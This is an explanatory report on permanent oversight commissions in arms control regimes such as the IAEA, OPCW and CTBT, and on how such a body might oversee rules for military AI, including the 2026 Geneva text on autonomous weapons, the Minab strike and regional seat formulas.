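# Standing oversight commissions in arms control regimes and their use for military AI

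## What an oversight commission is and which arms treaties have one

An oversight commission is a permanent treaty body that supervises how member states carry out an arms control agreement, including between their full meetings. Those meetings usually take place only once a year or once every several years. The body may be called a board, council or commission. The two best-known examples belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

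Governments are arguing over rules for military AI, mostly for autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems. Autonomous weapon systems, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Decision-support systems propose targets or courses of action to a human who formally decides. No oversight commission exists for either. Anyone who proposes one has to decide what sort of body it should be and what it may do, and can draw on nearly seventy years of trial and error in arms control.

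### Why states want a permanent body

Two states can check each other's compliance with a treaty directly. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same beside a plant in Utah. This arrangement is unworkable for a treaty with many members because the number of pairs is too large. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), for example, has 193 parties, which makes 18,528 pairs of states.

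In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) compare who supplied the inspectors in bilateral and multilateral treaties, using 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties themselves supplied the inspectors 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, which is roughly ten times the bilateral rate but still less than half. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a neutral staff solves the coordination problem and produces findings that an accused state cannot so easily dismiss as political.

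A permanent body also gives states a place to raise doubts about compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such body with powers of inspection, and its parties rely on consultation and on what each state chooses to report. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme under the convention until defectors exposed it. A commission does not guarantee detection either. An opposition group, rather than the IAEA, revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. But the IAEA then sent inspectors, and its board could report Iran to the UN Security Council.

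Most of the work is routine. OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) covers four days in March 2026, when the council noted five progress reports on the elimination of Syria's chemical weapons programme, welcomed 14 inspections of facilities for abandoned chemical weapons, and filled a vacancy on a financial advisory body. The council also had a dispute before it. Five European states had asked for clarification from Russia on 5 March, and the chairperson forwarded the request the same day, before the session opened. If the states could have turned only to an annual conference, they would have had to wait until the autumn.

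### Three organs and the traffic between them

The OPCW has three organs under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Every member state has one vote in the conference of the parties, which sets policy, adopts the budget and elects the executive council. The council's 41 member states serve two-year terms and handle compliance between conferences. A Director-General heads the technical secretariat, the permanent staff that includes the inspectors. The council answers to the conference and supervises the secretariat.

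Routine business goes to the conference for a decision. The secretariat drafts the budget, the council considers it and submits it, and the conference adopts it. The conference also appoints the Director-General on the council's recommendation. Both items were on the agenda when 157 states met in November 2025, along with elections to the council, according to OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). The secretariat negotiates the arrangements for inspecting a particular site with the state concerned, and the council can approve them without referring them to the conference.

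A doubt about compliance climbs by stages:

1. The secretariat tries to clear it up with the state in question.
2. If that fails, the secretariat must inform the council.
3. The council consults the state and may ask it to put things right by a set date.
4. If the council thinks more is necessary, it can inform all the parties, bring the matter to the conference, or recommend measures to the conference.
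5. In cases of particular gravity and urgency, the council goes directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

The council cannot impose penalties itself at any of these steps. It can only make requests, publicise the matter and refer it to a higher body.

The arrangement depends on a staff that no government controls, so the convention forbids the Director-General and the inspectors to take instructions from any state. This rule did not stop the conference from dismissing the first Director-General, José Bustani, in 2002 at the request of the United States, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later quashed the dismissal and awarded Bustani damages.

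The conference can also delegate decisions to the council. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights and privileges, and made their return conditional on a report by the Director-General that Syria had completed certain measures. After the Assad government fell, the council encouraged the conference to review the suspension. In November 2025 the conference delegated the decision to the council, stating in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that this created no precedent. The council restored the rights on 9 July 2026. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, it did so by consensus, on a Qatari draft that 67 states sponsored. Delegation probably saved time, since the conference normally meets once a year and the council holds three regular sessions, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*.

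### Four types of body

The OPCW's full membership elects a limited number of states to a council that acts on behalf of all members. The IAEA's equivalent, the Board of Governors, has 35 members. Thirteen hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 for two years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) provides for an elected council of 51, but the council does not exist because the treaty, which states signed in 1996, has never entered into force. In the meantime, a preparatory commission of the signatory states, with a provisional secretariat in Vienna, runs the treaty's monitoring network.

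Elected regional commissions resemble these councils but are smaller, and each serves a zone where states have renounced nuclear weapons. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the agency OPANAL has a general conference, a council of five states and a secretary-general. In Africa, the parties to the Treaty of Pelindaba elect twelve states to the African Commission on Nuclear Energy, taking into account regional balance and how far each country has developed nuclear science, according to the Namibian Uranium Association's *The African Commission on Nuclear Energy*. Both zones leave the inspection of nuclear material to the IAEA, so these commissions supervise their treaties without an inspectorate of comparable size.

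The treaty that set up the African Commission on Nuclear Energy entered into force in 2009, and the parties elected the commission's first members in November 2010, according to WMD Junction's *The Treaty of Pelindaba*. By October 2024 the parties had expressed concern about recent events that had harmed the commission's work and its secretariat, as SAnews reported in *African countries reaffirm commitment to nuclear weapons treaty* (2024). The commission has survived, and elections to it were held again in June 2026, according to Radio Algérie's *Algeria Re-elected to the African Commission on Nuclear Energy* (2026).

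In a consultative commission, the parties, usually two or a few states, discuss compliance directly, with no elected members and no majority vote. The Soviet Union and the United States set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 for their first missile agreements. Later treaties on strategic nuclear weapons created the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission and then, under New START, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Wasil and colleagues describe the joint commission as a confidential forum of diplomats, military officials and technical experts that met several times a year and decided by consensus.

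Such a body costs little and can be convened quickly, but it lasts only as long as both sides take part. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission had not met since October 2021 when the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023. Russia then announced that it would no longer take part in the treaty's verification and consultative provisions (Congressional Research Service, 2023). New START expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) treats that date as the end of the last binding transparency framework for American and Russian strategic forces. A commission with more members can survive withdrawals, as the consultative commission of the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights, did after the United States and Russia left.

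The last type is a panel of individual experts whom states elect but who do not represent them. Human rights treaties routinely use such panels, but arms control treaties rarely do. The nearest example is the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which belongs to the laws of war. Its 15 members serve in a personal capacity and can investigate alleged grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, but states have seldom called on it. The OPCW has a board of independent scientists, but the Director-General appoints them and they only advise.

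The table lists the main bodies. The IAEA and OPCW membership figures come from Wasil and colleagues, and the figure for Africa comes from the American Nuclear Society's *New tripartite agreement aims for nuclear advancements in Africa* (2026). The founding year for the joint commission is the year the parties signed its treaty.

| Body | Founded | Membership | Type | Operating in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
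| IAEA Board of Governors | 1957 | 178 states in the agency (2024), 35 on the board | Elected council | Yes |
| OPANAL Council | 1969 | 33 states in the agency, 5 on the council | Elected regional commission | Yes |
| Standing Consultative Commission | 1972 | Soviet Union (later Russia) and United States | Consultative commission | No |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | 1991 | Soviet Union (later Russia and other successor states) and United States | Consultative commission | No |
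| International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission | 1991 | 15 individuals | Elected expert panel | Yes, rarely used |
| Open Skies Consultative Commission | 1992 | About 30 states | Consultative commission | Yes, without Russia and the United States |
| CTBT Executive Council | Treaty of 1996 | 51 seats planned | Elected council | No, only a preparatory commission |
| OPCW Executive Council | 1997 | 193 states in the organisation, 41 on the council | Elected council | Yes |
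| African Commission on Nuclear Energy | 2010 | 43 states have ratified, 12 on the commission | Elected regional commission | Yes |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission | 2011 | Russia and United States | Consultative commission | No, its treaty expired in February 2026 |

### The UN regional groups

When a conference elects a smaller council, the seats must be divided among regions. The usual starting point is the five regional groups that UN members use to share out posts. Africa has 54 states, Asia and the Pacific 54, Latin America and the Caribbean 33, and Eastern Europe 23. Western European and Other States has 28 full members, and the United States is counted as part of the group in elections.

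The UN regional groups began as informal bargains. The General Assembly adopted the present scheme for sharing seats only in 1971, when it separated Africa from Asia. The groups reflect Cold War politics as much as geography: Australia, New Zealand and Israel belong to the Western group, and Russia belongs to the Eastern European one. The OPCW fills its council from these five groups, using a formula that also gives weight to the chemical industry. The IAEA and the CTBT each define their own regions.

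### How common oversight is

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has built a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817. The first version appeared in June 2024 and an enlarged one a year later, according to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026, about 60 practitioners, researchers and students spent two days working on the data, which led to several short studies.

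One of them, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. The highest is verified compliance, where an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states say they are doing. Under demonstrated compliance, states report on themselves and nobody checks. Under consultation, parties can raise concerns but no binding mechanism follows. The lowest level is no oversight at all, and it is also the most populated, with nearly 40% of the agreements. (The study's own heading says 40% of "weapons", which would be a different and much harder thing to count.)

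States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, and that the opportunity for it has passed.

The count is good evidence that states often choose to have no oversight, and that they stopped writing verification into new treaties after the 1990s. It is weaker evidence about commissions, because the study's top level is broader than its definition and includes treaties that had only a consultative commission. Among its examples of verified agreements are INF and START, under which the two parties inspected each other. The zero for the 2000s also covers only new treaties. The IAEA and the OPCW kept inspecting throughout that decade, and the African commission, whose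 treaty dates from 1996, only started work in 2010.

Counting mechanisms cannot show whether oversight works. For *Who watches the watchers*, an essay on power in verification regimes, Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi coded the same 128 agreements and found that the authority to monitor and the burden of compliance rise almost together, while the power to contest a finding lags behind. Mangipudi concedes that coding shows whether a mechanism exists but not on whom it falls, and gives the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which looks mild by its coded mechanisms but in practice puts the burden of inspection on the states without nuclear weapons.

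Strict verification provisions also do not seem to keep a treaty alive. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using weights they chose themselves. The four highest scores went to START I (58.69) and New START (56.84), which have expired; INF (53.74), which collapsed; and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.82), which the United States left in 2018. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82 and is still in force. These outcomes do not prove that inspection failed while it lasted. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that both superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand access. If they are right, any comparison of treaties with and without oversight is partly a comparison of the politics behind them. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues,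 2026) similarly found that neither the number of verification mechanisms nor the presence of dispute procedures had a statistically significant link to whether signatories went on to ratify. Judging a commission therefore requires looking at what it did in particular cases.

### Which type would suit military AI

In their study of inspection, Andersson Sundén and colleagues call for a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, partly because of how the OPCW involves industry, and advise against giving the job to the IAEA. They set aside whether the United States and China would agree to it. They discuss an AI treaty in general, with an emphasis on monitoring computing power, so applying their proposal to autonomous weapons or targeting software extends what they wrote.

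The precedents suggest that an agreement between two or three military powers would most likely come with a consultative commission, which they could set up quickly but any of them could paralyse by staying away. They also suggest that a treaty with a hundred members would need an elected council and its own staff. However, *Who watches the watchers* compared agreements by size and found that the multilateral ones offered more room for consultation but weaker powers of inspection. A regional commission looks hard to copy for now, because the existing ones rely on the IAEA's inspectors and military AI has no equivalent.

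The speed of change in AI is also an argument for letting the council decide more on its own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, so a conference that meets once a year could find its rules out of date at every meeting. The OPCW's conference gave its council more authority for Syria as a one-off and warned that this set no precedent. A treaty on military AI would probably have to delegate this authority from the start.

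## Which rules on military AI a commission would oversee

OPCW inspectors know what to look for because the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon and has an annex of chemicals that states must declare. Inspectors of military AI would have no such definition or list, because states have agreed on no binding rules written for military AI. The closest is a non-binding text that a group of government experts in Geneva adopted by consensus in September 2026, which covers only autonomous weapons.

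### Three objects of regulation

Most of the diplomacy on military AI has been about autonomous weapon systems. The idea is older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a munition from the 1990s, circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into a radar it finds. Its operators choose the area and the time, but not the individual target.

Decision-support systems combine satellite images, intercepted calls and other data into a list of proposed targets, and an officer accepts or rejects each one. Israel has reportedly used such systems in Gaza, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The same program could select targets for an autonomous weapon if its output went straight to a launcher, so the only difference between the two systems may be whether a person presses a key to approve each target.

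AI in nuclear command is a separate matter, covering the systems that warn of an attack, advise leaders and transmit a launch order. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rule most often proposed for them is that a human must make any decision to use those weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this rule for their two countries in November 2024. With so few states involved, a consultative commission might be enough to oversee it.

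### The Geneva text

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties and works by consensus. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems consists mostly of diplomats and military lawyers who speak for their governments. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, chaired by a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. He gave the group a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises as the talks go on. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026) lists versions of the text dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, two draft reports, and the final report.

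The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has five boxes, covering characterisation, applicable law, prohibitions and restrictions, measures before and during use, and accountability. The final report puts the same material into numbered paragraphs, though delegations changed much of it in the last week. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which allows for anything from a treaty to a list of good practices. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the CCW's Review Conference ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

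### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In December 2025, Box I described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The September wording, which international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), now requires only that the components be "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes death, again without a human operator's intervention.

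Sari thinks it matters that the new wording drops "functionally integrated". A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the old wording left the station out. The new wording is looser. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, one sensor may spot the target today and a different one tomorrow, and nobody can say in advance which combination makes up the weapon. The Chair told delegations that the two versions mean the same thing. If Sari is right, a commission could not tell what its rules cover by looking at one piece of equipment.

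According to the United Nations transcript, on the last day of the session the Chair also recorded the understanding that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, and that the group had declined to make it depend on design purpose or primary function. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. A commission for autonomous weapons would have an easier task because it would have to establish a system's capability without having to prove intent, although a software update can quickly change that capability.

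In explaining an exception, the Chair also said that a system remains autonomous if people give it only a category of targets and it decides which objects in that category to attack. This implies that a system falls outside the rules if the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation. That fits poorly with a test of capability, because the same missile could be inside or outside the rules depending on what its operators decided before launch.

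States have also argued over single words:

- **"Lethal".** China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that wanted to keep it, while France wanted a wide characterisation, as Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reported. Under the December text, a system that can kill stays covered even when its users only damage objects or injure people with it. The September wording builds loss of life into the characterisation itself, but the Chair's reading also covers any system with the capability, whatever its use on the day.
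- **"Identify".** The Pentagon's own directive on autonomy speaks of weapons that select and engage targets. "Identify" adds another task that the machine has to perform, which makes the class smaller. A state could argue that its analysts had identified the target and that the weapon merely selected and struck it. A 2024 draft had "identify and/or select", which would have closed that gap.
- **Existing defences.** In its briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament lists the inclusion of existing defensive systems among the controversial points. Many warships carry guns that can find and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. The December text left room to exclude "certain types of systems" later.

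### Prohibitions, restrictions and human control

The group's draft follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach. During the final week, Switzerland described it as clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The American delegate thought the draft handled this approach well.

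The first tier of rules in the December text prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. It also prohibits their use "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires, and prohibits attacks on civilians with them. International humanitarian law already forbids armies to do these things with any weapon. The prohibitions do not name any particular design, so an inspector visiting a depot could not identify a prohibited item.

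In *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. This ban would define a class of weapon by what it attacks.

The December text also had a paragraph close to classic arms control. States were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. They could keep "the minimum quantity necessary" for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy these weapons once they no longer needed them. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has a similar exception. On 3 September 2026 the Chair deleted the paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, and the Chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Belgium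 and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted the lack of any mention of transfer and diversion. This was probably the week's most serious loss for a commission, because arms inspectors have experience in counting stocks, factories and exports.

The second tier covers autonomous weapons that can be lawful. Its centre is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that lets the necessary degree of control vary with the situation. An operator may need to watch a weapon closely in a town and hardly at all on the open sea. The December text lists measures by which states should ensure it:

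1. A responsible chain of command, with a human who assesses the legal obligations.
2. Limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
3. No significant change to the mission's parameters by the system itself, including through learning in real time.
4. A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.
5. A defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

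Governments agree that the human role matters but disagree about whether the law already requires human control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch reads the final report as affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report's references to human control and judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control. A week later, Russia called human control an important element in complying with the law but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

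This disagreement would decide when a commission could find a breach. If human control is a duty in its own right, a state breaches it by fielding a weapon that nobody can supervise, even if the weapon never hits a civilian. If human control is only a means of obeying the older rules, the commission could find a breach only after an unlawful attack, and would have to show that poor control contributed to it. The September text allows either reading.

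### Measures before use and accountability afterwards

Most of the practical duties are in the last two boxes. Before deploying a weapon, and where applicable throughout its life, states should test it (including in realistic simulations), train its operators, and counter data bias and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. They should also make sure commanders and operators understand what the weapon can and cannot do.

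The group debated how much people must be able to know about a system. At an online consultation in January 2026, participants complained that the text had no language on predictability, traceability and reliability (Acheson 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Human Rights Watch found that the final report had lost its references to all of these and to explainability. The report also lost its references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and its scope narrowed from international law in general to humanitarian law. The remaining requirement, in the Chair's summary, is that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Of the lost terms, traceability would have been the most useful to a commission, because an investigator can reconstruct little without a record of what a system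 did.

The accountability box starts from the principle that states and people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine. States should provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training. They must also take appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations committed by people or on territory under their jurisdiction.

### What the text has on reviews, reporting and institutions

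A commission's work would depend on the exact wording of a few sentences. Under the December text, states "should" conduct legal reviews to determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". They should also review later changes that have "a significant impact" on how the weapon finds and attacks targets, or on its expected effects. These recommendations were in addition to any legal obligations a state already had. Türkiye's statement suggests that by the last day in September the paragraph on reviews contained a "must", which Türkiye took to reflect only each state's existing obligations. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to review new weapons, but Türkiye, Israel and the United States have not joined that protocol.

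The December text has one sentence on sharing information between states. In connection with legal reviews, "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States is encouraged", subject to "national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". A state could satisfy this by describing how its review office works, without sharing any of its reviews.

States must ensure "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that may involve violations. Because these mechanisms are internal, the reports go up a state's own chain of command, and no other government has a right to see them. The Chair said on 3 September that one of the closing paragraphs now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Judging by that paragraph's place in the draft, the Chair probably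 meant the one on incidents.

The December text contains no provisions for consultation between states, declarations, inspections or complaints, and it creates no secretariat or commission. Such provisions are possible in this forum, since the CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines requires its parties to report and meet every year and to consult one another about compliance problems. A body overseeing autonomous weapons would need at least these requirements, but that is an inference from precedent, and the expert group did not propose them.

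### Voluntary commitments

Outside the CCW, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) has produced political declarations that cover military AI in general, including decision support and nuclear command.

The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a call to action that invited states to draw up national frameworks and stressed human responsibility. About 60 countries supported it, including China and the United States. The Seoul summit of 2024 produced a "blueprint" with more detail on legal reviews, testing, training and human accountability. It also included a commitment to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to early-warning software as well as the launch order. China did not endorse the blueprint.

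The third summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles. China and the United States did not sign. One principle encourages states to share information about their national oversight arrangements where national security permits. That wording is about as weak as the CCW's sentence on voluntary exchange.

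A Global Commission set up by the Dutch government as an advisory panel, not a treaty body, published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. *Responsible by Design* mainly recommends that militaries build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the first design onwards and keep them in force throughout its life. It also recommends that decisions to use nuclear weapons remain under human control.

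A commission could use the terms defined in these documents, but it would get hardly any authority from them. A state that has only endorsed a declaration has no obligation to explain itself to anyone, and support has fallen as the commitments have become more specific.

### The strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

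AI's role in the strike is still unclear. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. According to The Next Web, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that Anthropic did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Nobody has shown publicly that the software proposed the school as a target, or that officers without it would have noticed that their information was old.

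The answer would make no difference under a treaty limited to autonomous weapons. If a person approved the target, the weapon did not select and engage it without human intervention, so the expert group's characterisation of autonomous weapons does not apply. SIPRI makes the same distinction for decision-support systems in general. Even if an inquiry found that the software had misled everyone involved, no prohibition or duty to test or investigate in the Geneva text would cover the case. The ordinary law of war would still oblige the attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, but a commission for autonomous weapons would have no mandate to examine whether they had.

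Adding the words "human control" to such a treaty would not solve this, since a human was reportedly in control. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people work in parallel and planners prepare lists in advance, so this figure does not measure how long anyone looked at the school. But it does suggest that the rules would have to cover how old the data behind a target may be, how much time and information a reviewer must have, and what record remains of the software's proposal and the officer's reasons. The Geneva text has no such rules for decision-support systems.

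### What an outside body could check

The candidate rules differ greatly in what an outsider could verify. The table sorts them into bans on a type of system, duties to follow a process, and standards of judgement. These categories and the evidence in the third column are inferences from how arms control bodies work, since the Geneva text does not assign anyone to check compliance.

| Candidate rule | Kind | What an outside body could examine | Origin |
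|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Type of system | Sensors, targeting software, test results | ICRC proposal |
| No production, stocks or transfer of systems that cannot comply with the law | Type of system | Factories, depots, export records | December 2025 text, deleted in September 2026 |
| Legal review before deployment and after significant changes | Process | Whether a review exists, its date and what it covered | Geneva text |
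| Testing and operator training | Process | Test reports, training records | Geneva text |
| Internal investigation of incidents | Process | Number of cases, their files and outcomes | Geneva text |
| Human decision on nuclear use | Process | Written launch procedures, if a state would show them | Seoul summit |
| Human judgement and control that suit the context | Judgement | The facts of a particular attack | Geneva text |
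| Effects that users can anticipate and limit | Judgement | Test data and the facts of a particular attack | Geneva text |

A ban on a type of system most resembles successful arms control, and it would let a commission act before anyone is hurt. It works best when the banned system has a physical signature. A drone that attacks on its own and one that waits for an operator's approval may be the same aircraft with different software, so even a clear ban would be harder to check than a ban on a class of missile. The deleted paragraph had a further weakness because it prohibited possession of weapons that cannot comply with the law. Inspectors would have needed a legal opinion on each model before they could count any weapons.

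Standards of judgement come closest to addressing what people fear, but they are the hardest rules for an outside body to oversee. Whether control was adequate depends on what the commander knew, how busy the area was and how the weapon had behaved before. An investigator could assess this after a particular attack if the state opened its records, but a routine inspection could not settle it. The December text already lists target types, duration, area and number of engagements as things to limit, but it sets no values. A treaty could turn part of the standard into a procedural duty by requiring states to set those limits in writing before each mission and keep the records for inspectors to check.

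Procedural duties are therefore the most workable basis for a commission, at least at first. They apply to decision-support systems as easily as to weapons, and they would outlast changes in technology better than a list of banned designs. Their drawback is that they also reward states for producing paperwork. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require a state to share source code or training data. A commission could respect that and still ask for the date, scope and signature of every weapons review, but it would struggle to tell a thorough review from a hurried one.

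## How seats are shared among regions and filled by election

States will want to know which governments sit on a commission that judges whether they reviewed a weapon properly. The IAEA's founders argued over this question in 1955, and its member states still do. The IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBT all give each region a share of the seats, and give states with more of the relevant technology a better chance of filling them.

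### Three formulas

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives nine of its council's 41 seats to Africa, nine to Asia, five to Eastern Europe, seven to Latin America and the Caribbean, and ten to Western European and other states. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. Sixteen of the 41 seats go "as a rule" to the states with the most significant chemical industry in their region, judged by internationally published data: three in Africa, four in Asia, one in Eastern Europe, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and five in the Western group. The regions must also consider "other regional factors" when they pick these states, so they can pass over a large producer.

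The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members. Ten are the states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of uranium and other source materials. The rest are the most advanced states in each of the agency's eight areas not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 members. Five come from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, and one each from South-East Asia and the Pacific and from the Far East. The remaining two seats rotate among areas in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. North America has no elected seats because Canada and the United States both hold designated seats.

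The first Board, in 1957, had only 23 members, but the formula for choosing them was more complicated, with extra seats for uranium producers and for a supplier of technical assistance. Israel complained that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method", according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition based on the agency's archives.

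The CTBT's council would have 51 seats in six regions, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). Africa has ten, North America and Western Europe ten, Latin America and the Caribbean nine, South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East eight, Eastern Europe seven, and the Middle East and South Asia seven. The regions fill them in three ways:

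- **Capability.** At least a third of each region's seats go to states with nuclear capabilities relevant to the treaty. The region may also count the monitoring stations a state hosts, its expertise in monitoring and its payments to the budget, in whatever order of priority the region prefers. With rounding, this comes to at least 20 seats.
- **The alphabet.** One seat per region goes to the state that has waited longest for a turn, and English alphabetical order breaks ties.
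- **Rotation or election.** The region fills the rest from among all its members.

The alphabetical seat is the only one in the three treaties that a state can get just by waiting its turn. This arrangement is untested because the treaty that creates the seat is not in force.

### Terms, slates and contested votes

Elected members serve for about two years in all three systems. The IAEA bars its elected members from standing again for the following term, but its Board can designate the same advanced states every year. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no bar on re-election, so Ukraine was able to win a seat for 2024–2026 and then another for 2026–2028.

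Each regional group usually works out whose turn it is and nominates as many candidates as it has seats, which diplomats call a clean slate, and the conference of the parties approves them. If the group cannot agree, there are more candidates than seats and every member of the organisation votes, so the region loses control of who fills its seats.

An unwritten regional share gave Africa and the Middle East little protection in the IAEA's early elections. The agency's negotiators had an informal understanding that the area would get one of three unassigned elected seats on the Board, but at the first election, in 1957, the conference passed over the area's candidate, Morocco. In 1961 the conference adopted by acclamation an amendment to guarantee the area three elected seats, yet at the same session it again failed to elect an African state. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend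 without a vote, which some members called second-class membership, according to Mayhew. The problem eased only when the amendment took effect in 1963 and wrote the guarantee into the statute.

### Russia's four defeats at the OPCW

Russia sat on the OPCW's council without a break until the conference of November 2023, when four Eastern European states competed for three seats and Russia received the fewest votes (The Moscow Times, *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board*, 2023). It has stood and lost every year since, including in 2024 (Babel, *Russia was again not accepted into the Executive Council*), in 2025, when Ukraine won a seat (TASS, *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*; Krychkovska, *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, 2025), and in the latest vote, for which Ukraine's foreign minister gave the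 figures (Ukrinform, *Росія вчетверте поспіль не пройшла до Виконавчої ради Організації із заборони хімзброї*, 2026).

| Election | Eastern European seats open | Winners | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 3 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | Last of four |
| November 2024 | 2 | Czechia 128, North Macedonia 86 | 56 |
| November 2025 | 3 | Slovenia 122, Slovakia 107, Ukraine 99 | 51 |
| November 2026 | 2 | Poland 117, Estonia 111 | 46 |

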